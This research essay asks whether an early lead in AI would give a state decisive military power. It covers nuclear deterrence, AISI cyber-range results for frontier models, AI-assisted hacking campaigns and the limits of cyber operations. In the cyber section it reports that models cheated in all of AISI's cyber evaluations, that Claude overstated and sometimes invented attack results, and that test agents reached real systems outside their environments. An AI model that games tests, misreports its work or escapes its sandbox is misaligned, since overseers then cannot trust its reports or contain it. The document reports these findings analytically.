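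That record is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from human hackers. If their results were modest because experts are scarce, a million artificial experts might do better. The argument about air gaps is stronger, though air gaps can be crossed. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. But that was one plant, and crippling a rival's armed forces would require getting into many isolated systems at about the same time.

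Weisiger ends by arguing that military success need not bring political success. The United States had more than enough military power in Iraq and Afghanistan and still could not impose the governments it wanted. He doubts that AI propaganda would have helped, since no message can persuade people to act against their core interests, and people who suspect a machine wrote it may resist harder. His argument applies to conquest and occupation, but not to a state that only wants to steal a design or keep an enemy's ships in port for a week, because that state doesn't need to win anybody over.

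### Why nuclear retaliation limits any advantage

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", makes a narrower argument that is harder to rebut. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, but Fearon thinks its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, but that this has given them little ability to coerce the regime on issues it cares about.

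Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. Between nuclear states, he thinks, conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the stakes then matters at least as much as its conventional strength. AGI could make a state far stronger without making it care more about the stakes, so the extra strength would help it less than one might expect.

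To escape the auction, a state would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Suppose, for the first strike, that the rival has 50 submarines, launchers and other targets, and that the attacker has the same independent chance, q, of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is q⁵⁰. If q is 90%, that is about 0.5%, and five targets survive on average. If better AI raises q to 99%, the chance of complete success rises to about 60%. In the other 40% of cases at least one target survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Real failures would not be independent, since a decoy that works once may work everywhere. Fearon also doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an unrehearsed strike, so the attacker might not know q.

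Cutting off the order to fire would not be enough to prevent nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on command networks would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that British missile submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, designed to retaliate automatically if an attack had killed its leaders.

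A missile shield would also leave gaps. A rival could smuggle small bombs into the country or send underwater drones towards its ports, and Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that no missile defence would stop. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if AGI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could be moved into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Some of these countermeasures are cheap. Winter-Levy says that decoys often cost much less than interceptors, and Lalwani points out that netting over roads can help hide mobile launchers. A 2019 commentary in War on the Rocks suggested that deception might turn out to be AI's most important military use. Fearon relies less on price than on the point that a defender only has to leave the attacker unsure. But he admits he is not sure what anyone could do if an AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run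 a rival's nuclear forces.

### Could AI find what is hidden?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could make missile defence affordable. Defence is uneconomic if it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but Pimpale expects AI to take over much of the design, integration and production work that makes military hardware expensive. By the mid-2030s, costs for the country with the AI lead might fall tenfold or more. It might build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile. It could then afford radar and laser satellites to spot submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts the ability to disarm every rival without suffering unacceptable damage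 as a decisive strategic advantage.

Pimpale's figures do not establish a tenfold saving. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the other 31% to 51% of spending would remain, so costs would be only two to three times lower. A tenfold saving would require AI to cut that remainder, which includes factory labour and materials, by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale has reasons to expect some reduction there, since much of the price of a specialised component pays for engineering and testing, but he doesn't show that it would be that large.

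Physics may be the bigger obstacle. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar (listening for submarines without sending out sound) improves detection, and only gradually. He thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades, which contradicts Pimpale's hopes for satellites. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, are less definite. They think new technologies in combination could track submarines and mobile launchers persistently, but could also help hide and protect them. Sanchez's forecast might fail if AI sped up research as much as Aschenbrenner expects. But Pimpale's plan would still require building satellites and drones, so it is not a software-only use,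 and a rival would see much of the construction in time to respond.

Winter-Levy suggests that a better model might go through satellite images and intercepted signals that the United States probably already has, and so shrink the area in which a mobile launcher could be hiding. Other states might not notice the improvement, so they might not know they needed new countermeasures. The former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller (2021) had already argued that widespread sensors and data analysis were making retaliatory forces vulnerable, perhaps including mobile missiles and submarines. Of the software-only uses, finding launchers this way is the best reply to Fearon, because the sensors already exist and only the analysis has to change. A partial precedent is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The Navy was good at this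 from the 1960s to the 1980s, but never good enough for a disarming strike.

The value of such a window depends on how much damage a leader would accept. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of a rival's arsenal is pointless if the other 10% gets through. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the calculation above, raising q from 90% to 99% cuts the average number of surviving targets from five to one half. Most academics would see little value in that reduction, but if the government's view is right, it might make a threat to escalate more believable.

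Fearon accepts that AGI might improve the odds of a first strike, but he expects the threatened state to protect its forces in response. He worries more about mutual fear in a crisis than about a planned attack. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that such fear may lead a state to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before an incoming warhead has landed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore treat AI's potential to locate nuclear weapons as a reason not to race.

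### Conflict below the nuclear threshold

Even if Fearon is right, his argument covers only large conquests and a nuclear rival's vital interests. He allows that the first state to use AGI well might seize or hold marginal territory, as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Such gains can be important. In one of his examples, better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

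Fearon makes a similar allowance for cyber operations. If one side alone could remove every intrusion from its own networks and disable the enemy's command and sensor systems, its conventional forces might gain a large but temporary advantage. This scenario resembles Mitre's splendid first cyber strike, though Fearon doesn't know whether it is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, he thinks the effect might slightly favor peace, because neither could trust its own systems enough to start a complicated operation.

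Nuclear deterrence may even leave more room for such contests. Cold War strategists described a stability-instability paradox, in which two states that both expect to avoid nuclear war feel freer to fight over smaller things. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* counts it among the Cold War debates that remain useful for thinking about AI.

Theft and sabotage fit this pattern better than coercion does. Coercion works only if the victim gives in, and Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear states extremely mixed, "to put it very generously". Theft doesn't require the victim to give in, and the victim may not discover it for years. Few governments would believe a threat to answer the theft of a missile design with a nuclear strike. Quiet sabotage of a rival's research has the same advantages.

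Modest gains could also add up when one helps produce another. Stolen designs can shorten weapons research, and better intelligence can help cyber units find targets. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack on command networks might give the attacker more time to find submarines and launchers. Over several years, a state with many such gains could build stronger conventional forces and win disputes that its rival cared less about. If its survival were at stake, though, a weaker nuclear state could still keep raising the risk of nuclear war. States without nuclear weapons lack this last resort, and Weisiger expects the gap to widen between militaries that use AI well and those that do not.

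### Where the three views part

Few of these writers discuss every point in the table, so some entries are inferences from their general position.

| Point | Advantage can come early | Software has its own bottlenecks | Gains do not decide conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber effects | Many artificial experts could disable a rival's systems | Approvals and management limit how many operations a unit can run | Attacks improve, but isolated and duplicated systems survive |
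| Intelligence | Models read what analysts have no time for | Access comes quickly, good use slowly | Searching improves, but rivals hide and deceive |
| Planning | Staffs can examine many more plans | Staffs adopt it early, but commanders are slow to hand over decisions | The best plan is still a gamble |
| Weapons research | Decades of progress fit into a few years | Testing, production and training set the pace | Rivals find countermeasures, and cities stay exposed |
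| Influence | A small team can write for many audiences | Quick to start, with modest gains | Distrust grows, but people keep to their core interests |
| Network access | Takes weeks or months | May outlast the lead | Matters little on vital interests |
| History | The Gulf War | Radio, electric factories and army drones | North Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan |
| Duration of a lead | Long enough to act, perhaps to become permanent | Too short for effective adoption | Rarely long enough to remove a rival's power to retaliate |

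## What AI systems can do in cyber operations, and whether defenders gain as much

Supporters and critics of the early-advantage view mostly agree that cyber operations are the most likely exception to slow military adoption. Governments have also measured them closely, and much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone.

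### A network attack in 32 steps

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, works alone, and can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

| Model | Month of result (2026) | Complete attacks |
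|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |

The April and May results come from two AISI reports, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, respectively. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the July test, which AISI ran with its American counterpart. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that its developer later released for anyone to download.

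Each model had ten attempts, so luck could explain some of the differences in the table, but not the longer trend. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on short expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. That range centres on the computers that run industrial machinery. The earlier version had failed because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with machinery.

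Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run real network because they contained deliberate weaknesses, had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that frontier systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied a lot from run to run, they struggled with long sequences of steps, and they left signs that defenders could notice. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model reached its goal as well as whether it did.

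### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also measures models' time horizons on a set of shorter, self-contained tasks. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend.

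Other measurements give similar rates. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general from the results of the research organisation METR.

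The estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks. Only six tasks in AISI's set would take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have timed themselves on these tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use the set to find where the model would fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, so the results understate what models can do with more tokens.

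If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a state with a six-month lead would have models that could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as those its rival's models could handle. The lead would count most against moderately secure networks, because both sides' models might get into a weak network and neither side's into a very strong one.

### A better-defended network

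AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, shows how sharp such a threshold can be. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the totals at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

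Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI's hardened cyber range took five months to build, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models a goal but no method. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

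At these prices, a hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $17,000. This supports the argument about scarce expert labour, since a government could afford far more attempts than its human teams have time for. All 23 successes were against the same network, so the perfect record shows that the models can repeat a success reliably, but not what share of hardened networks they could break into.

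Zero Energy also lacked some important defences. Its machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and AISI had to turn off some standard security features for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work. A state that develops its own model could do the same, but an ordinary customer would have to get around the safeguards.

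The test's lack of human defenders matters most for military use. A median run of 15 hours would give a good security team time to notice and shut out the intruder. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade such a team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Armed forces and intelligence agencies usually guard their most important networks better than companies do, so those networks are closer to the actively defended kind that AISI has not yet tested.

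On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The designation was the company's own judgment, but AISI's later result fits the second criterion fairly well.

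### Use by real attackers

The best-known account of AI in a state's cyber operations comes from Anthropic. In November 2025 it reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese government sponsors, had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

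If human time fell by those percentages too, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because skilled people had to spend time checking Claude's claims. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

Outside security researchers questioned the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other defenders normally use to confirm an attack and look for it on their own networks. Critics also asked how the company had measured the 80% to 90%, pointed out that the group relied mostly on common hacking tools, and noted that an AI company benefits from stories about its product's capabilities. Their objections leave the size of AI's contribution uncertain, but they give little reason to doubt that the campaign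 happened.

Evidence that attackers use AI has since grown. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, a Brazilian news report, relays the NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attacks on British organisations had risen significantly since September 2026. The attackers combined software meant for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks took down some services and breached some systems. They used only known flaws and ordinary tools, but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. In 2026 AISI and some AI developers also disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside their test environments.

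The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, drew a similar conclusion in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quotes him as expecting an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. He did not think AI had created new ways to attack. The present danger is therefore greatest for organisations that neglected their security. A major military power's most sensitive networks are less likely to have been neglected, but such a power also depends on ports, power companies and suppliers, many of which are easier targets.

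### Finding, fixing and installing

A model that can break into a network can also help the owner find the network's weaknesses. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for security problems. It found and fixed several real ones, including a previously unnoticed flaw that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect a machine until someone writes a patch to fix it and installs the patch there. AI speeds up these stages unequally. Suppose a defender takes ten days to find a flaw, five to write and test the patch, and fifteen to install it everywhere. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls from 30 days to 16.5. Installation, slowed by people and old equipment, would then take up more than 90% of the remaining time, so finding flaws even faster would hardly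 help, which is another case of Amdahl's law.

Attackers do not face the delays that defenders face in installing patches. Publishing a patch also reveals that a flaw exists, so machines without the patch become easier targets. If attackers need five days to exploit the flaw, an organisation that installs the patch in fifteen days is exposed for ten. If AI cuts the attackers' time to six hours, the same organisation is exposed for almost fifteen days. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*, published in May 2025, reported an NCSC warning that attackers' time had already fallen to days and could fall to hours. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

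Many organisations can't work that fast. A hospital or power station has to test a patch first because installing it could interrupt service, and some old industrial systems cannot accept patches at all. Warships may have the same problem. One captain put off a software update during the fighting with the Houthis. Management can also be the obstacle. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, which collects reactions to an NCSC plan to use AI agents in national cyber defence, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks whether anyone will act on what large-scale scanning finds.

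### Giving defenders the model first

One way to help defenders is to give them a new model before attackers get it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the risk of cyberattacks and announced it with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies, including rival AI laboratories. The partners also received the newer version that did better in AISI's May tests, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

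If a software company uses the head start to find and repair a flaw before any attacker has an equally good model, most attackers never get a chance to exploit it. The length of the head start limits how much the company can repair. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best freely downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Once a model is available for download, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it.

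A four-month head start is long enough to find and patch many flaws in widely used software, whose makers can update millions of customers at once, but much too short to replace old equipment in power stations or military bases. The head start can also end early if somebody steals the model or a hostile state develops an equally capable one.

Early access has mixed effects for rival states. A patch for a common operating system protects everyone who installs it, including a rival's armed forces, so an American programme to repair such software would also close some openings that American cyber units might use. A government could keep some flaws secret for its own attacks, but that would leave its citizens and suppliers exposed to anyone else who found them. Repairs to a state's own military software don't help its rival, so the defensive advantage that Danzig expects from moving first would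 be clearest there.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

A RAND study published in 2026 examines how AI could change four competitions in warfare: cyber attack against cyber defence, quantity against quality, hiding against finding, and centralised against decentralised command.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from earlier writers that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then examined how AI might change each one. For example, defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, and an attacker has to get through every layer of protection. But attackers choose the time and the target, and may need to succeed only once. Lohn concluded that there was no single answer to which side AI would help more.

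The difficulty is partly that "balance" can mean how tempting it is to attack, how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, or how far one state can coerce another. These can change in different directions. AI might make minor break-ins far more common while making it harder to disable a well-prepared air force. The second change would matter more to the argument about racing.

According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, defenders would gain more if AI could reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm them and if they could keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and new tactics. They could then use their ability to slow intruders down, and AI's speed might bring aggressors little strategic benefit. CSET considers this outcome far from guaranteed, because AI systems have weaknesses of their own and an organisation that removes its manual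 controls may find it harder to keep working during an attack.

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives three reasons to worry more that attackers will benefit. The first is that if the best results require a lot of computing, an attacker can concentrate its spending on one target while a defender has to protect everything. This looks less serious for a single small network, since most companies could afford a test at Zero Energy's median cost of $168. But AISI has found that models do better with larger budgets. If an attacker spent $1 million on one network, the owner of a thousand networks would have to spend $1 billion to search each as thoroughly. Shared software partly offsets this, because one thorough search by its maker protects every customer who installs the patch.

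CNAS also expects AI to automate entire attacks. Sophisticated operations now take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which CNAS thinks helps explain the modest results of Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine. Zero Energy is a step towards such automation, but AISI's models began inside the network and only had to gain control of it, and a military needs more than an intrusion.

The last reason CNAS gives is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can run an unreliable model a hundred times and use the one attempt that works. If a defender's model wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers, it causes the kind of disruption the defender was trying to prevent. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout makes the same point about the NCSC's plan, and thinks AI is most useful to defenders for spotting and ranking problems and for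 stepping in early. Attackers will probably keep this advantage even as models improve, because defenders need near-perfect reliability before they can let a model act without approval.

Over a longer period, defenders have an advantage because a company can search its software for flaws before release, while attackers usually have to wait until it is on sale. If both use equally good models, the company should find most of the flaws the attackers would have found. This helps least with old systems that nobody maintains, and AI may lead people to write much more software, which CSET expects to give defenders more to protect. Even so, the defenders' head start suggests that attackers will gain most in the years before organisations have searched and repaired the software they already use.

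A state could exploit a lead in AI, but its opportunity against a particular target might end before the lead does, because the target doesn't need an equally good model to install a patch, disconnect a machine or notice an intruder. If the leader is six months ahead and its rival repairs the relevant flaws in one month, the leader has at most one month to use them, minus the time its own cyber units need to start using the model. A rival that repairs its systems slowly could remain exposed for all six months, and for longer if the flaws are still there when it gets an equivalent model.

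## From breaking in to a military effect

An intruder who controls a network achieves nothing of military value until they produce a cyber effect. This is a disruption, deception or theft, achieved through computers, that serves a military or political aim. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, counted more than 40 states with some sort of military cyber command, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force* (2022) notes that only a few carry out the most significant operations.

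Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, asks why even those few have achieved so little. Theorists, journalists and American officials long expected cyberattacks to have strategic (broad and lasting) effects, but nearly all publicly known operations have been tactical. He gives three reasons. Attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do. Complicated secrecy rules hinder them, for instance when campaign planners aren't cleared to know about a tool that would help them. And attackers can seldom assemble enough experts to run sophisticated operations on a large scale.

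Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three limits, but unequally. He thinks AI agents, which can pursue a goal with some independence, will greatly expand what cyber operations can do, mainly by easing the shortage of experts, which he regards as the tightest limit. A model can't change a government's secrecy rules, and predicting an effect requires facts about the target that the attacker may not have. How much extra expert labour would help therefore depends on how much of an operation is expert work.

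### The steps of an operation

A state cyber operation usually involves choosing a target, gaining and keeping access, learning how that particular system works, preparing an effect to suit it, getting approval, coordinating the attack's timing with other forces, and judging the result.

Choosing a target takes strategists, who work out how the damage would serve the aim, and "targeteers", who nominate targets, estimate the harm to bystanders and check for conflicts with other operations. Smeets imagines US Cyber Command wiping an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iran's foreign policy. Large agencies also map networks in advance. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, keeps a database of computers used by the engineers who run networks around the world. Models could do much of the mapping, but they are less able to judge which losses would change an enemy's behaviour,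 so the supply of expert labour limits only part of this step.

AI matters most in gaining access. Rob Joyce, then head of the National Security Agency's hacking unit, said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. AI can supply persistence cheaply, and AISI's tests suggest that this already works on unmonitored networks. Keeping access also takes patience. GCHQ worked its way into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011. Some targets also require a person on the spot, whose work AI programmers cannot do. For the Stuxnet attack in Iran, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic gathered intelligence that helped the attackers install and update the program.

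Attackers then have to learn how the system works, and for a power grid that means engineering as well as code. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* traces how Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, prepared its first attack on Ukraine's electricity supply. The group sent deceptive emails to power company staff in May 2014 and reached the control systems five months later. It took another 14 months to cut the power, which Maschmeyer attributes to learning how to operate the equipment. If a model that understood electrical engineering had reduced those 14 months to one, the operation would have taken six months instead of 19. The real saving might have been smaller, since the group may have been ready earlier and waited. Expert labour is probably the main limit at this stage, as long as the attacker can get the details of the particular installation.

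Preparing the effect depends more on equipment. The security specialist Dan Geer thinks it is harder to know what an attack tool will encounter, and how it should respond, than to find a flaw. Attackers therefore test their tools on cyber ranges, much as AISI tests models. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets contrasts European military ranges that cost a few million with a US Army project that costs about a billion. A model can write and revise the code much faster than a person, but the value of a test depends on how closely the range matches the target.

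Extra experts do little to speed up approval, because approval depends on authority. For Operation Glowing Symphony, a 2016 American campaign to disrupt the Islamic State's use of the internet, lawyers helped specify the mission checklist, the authorisation process and the plan for notifying others. Programs that spread by themselves are harder to approve because they are hard to call back. Smeets says that in Germany and the Netherlands a cyber command needs a mandate from parliament and cannot operate in peacetime. The Dutch command has never deployed independently. A model could draft the legal papers, but a unit that plans five times as many operations sends the same officials five times as many to approve. Sulmeyer told Axios that security programmes need a new chain of command as AI advances.

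A cyber operation is harder when it must take effect at a set time. Smeets compares this to theft. Anyone with a hammer can take a handbag from a parked car on a dark street, but taking one from a particular moving car at 2 p.m. requires a different level of preparation. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, argue that a state may not have the right capability when it wants to retaliate. It can prepare access in advance, but the owner may replace the compromised machine before the war starts. More expert labour would let a unit maintain access to more targets, so that some would still be usable when needed, but the unit still would not control the enemy's maintenance schedule or its own commander's timetable.

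Attackers often lack the information to judge whether a cyber operation worked. A photograph may show whether a bomb has destroyed a bridge, but a disabled computer can look like a working one. Even officials with access to classified information disagreed about the effect of cyber operations against the Islamic State. Ash Carter, then US defense secretary, argued that the military had offered few cyber options and that these were often ineffective, while some generals thought the operations had done a lot to disrupt the group's propaganda. Models could help analysts interpret the available evidence, but they can't supply evidence that the attacker has no means of collecting.

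### Five years for one plant

Stuxnet is still the usual example of a cyberattack with a precise physical effect. The United States and Israel allegedly built it to sabotage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Barack Obama inherited the programme from George W. Bush. He worried about its legality, but it gave him an option other than bombing or further diplomacy.

Forensic evidence cited by Maschmeyer indicates that Stuxnet took five years to develop. According to Smeets, the attackers mapped the installation, rebuilt part of it with centrifuges that had belonged to the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi, and repeatedly tested their code on them. One operation interfered with valves, and another changed the centrifuges' speed. The damage came at seemingly random times, so it looked like a series of faults, and Iran dismissed some of its scientists for incompetence.

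In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company discovered the program, which had spread far beyond Natanz. Analysts disagree about how much it delayed Iran's nuclear programme. One estimate is about a year, but sceptics point out that Iran kept enriching uranium throughout the sabotage.

Two governments with exceptional numbers of skilled hackers needed five years to attack this one plant. AI could have shortened that time by writing and revising the code, and perhaps by supplying some of the engineering knowledge. But the attackers would still have needed the Dutch agent, the Libyan centrifuges and a president willing to take the legal risk. Smeets also thinks the deception would be harder to repeat, because Iranian engineers whose centrifuges failed would now immediately suspect a cyberattack.

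The United States later prepared a much broader plan, Nitro Zeus, to disrupt infrastructure across Iran if nuclear negotiations failed. It never carried out the plan, so no publicly known operation has tested whether the most capable cyber force could do strategic damage.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer offers a general explanation for why operations like Stuxnet are rare. He considers hacking a form of subversion, like placing a spy inside an institution. In both cases the attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in a system that somebody else designed, and the operation usually fails if the victim discovers it. This creates a trilemma among three qualities:

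- Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect.
- Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets suffer.
- Control is how far the attacker governs the target system and the effects produced through it.

When attackers improve the speed, scale or control of a cyberattack, the other two tend to get worse. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes. Attacking more machines makes it more likely that one of the victims will notice. Limiting the damage to the intended targets takes extra work and usually means doing less damage.

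Maschmeyer tested this on five operations against Ukraine, four of which investigators attribute to Sandworm.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disrupted computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours |
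| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Blacked out part of the city at night | An error with network addresses prevented lasting damage, and power returned in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked the data of about 200 targets | The damage was reversible, and most victims were in Russia |

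Only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power. Sandworm hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program. The malware destroyed so much data that it reduced Ukraine's GDP for the year by about 0.5%. But Sandworm seems to have underestimated how fast it would spread. The attack led to American sanctions on Russia, and Ukraine continued to move towards the European Union.

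These cases fit the theory, though they are few and most come from one group. The preparation times are also hard to compare. The 31 months for the Kyiv attack include the 19 months spent on the earlier attack, so the more advanced version took only 12 more months. NotPetya took six months partly because Sandworm adapted existing malicious code and used tools leaked from American intelligence.

The leak provides a rough test of Sulmeyer's argument, since it gave Sandworm the results of work that would otherwise have required its own experts. The group could then attack quickly and on a huge scale, as Sulmeyer would expect if experts had been scarce. Its control did not improve, which is what Maschmeyer would expect. That may not bother criminals or reckless states, but it is a serious problem for a government that wants to disable an enemy's air defences without shutting down its allies'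 hospitals.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that this low estimate of how useful cyber operations are ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that states can use cyber operations for many purposes, but they tend to be less effective when the goal is more important and urgent. If he is right, cyber operations help least in a crisis between great powers, when an early lead in AI would be worth most.

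Better AI could weaken the trilemma without removing it. A team may become clumsier when it works faster, but a more skilled team can be both faster and more careful than a less skilled one. Maschmeyer allows that exceptionally skilled and lucky hackers might achieve all three qualities at once. AI would make that skill easier to obtain, and more attempts would make up for some bad luck.

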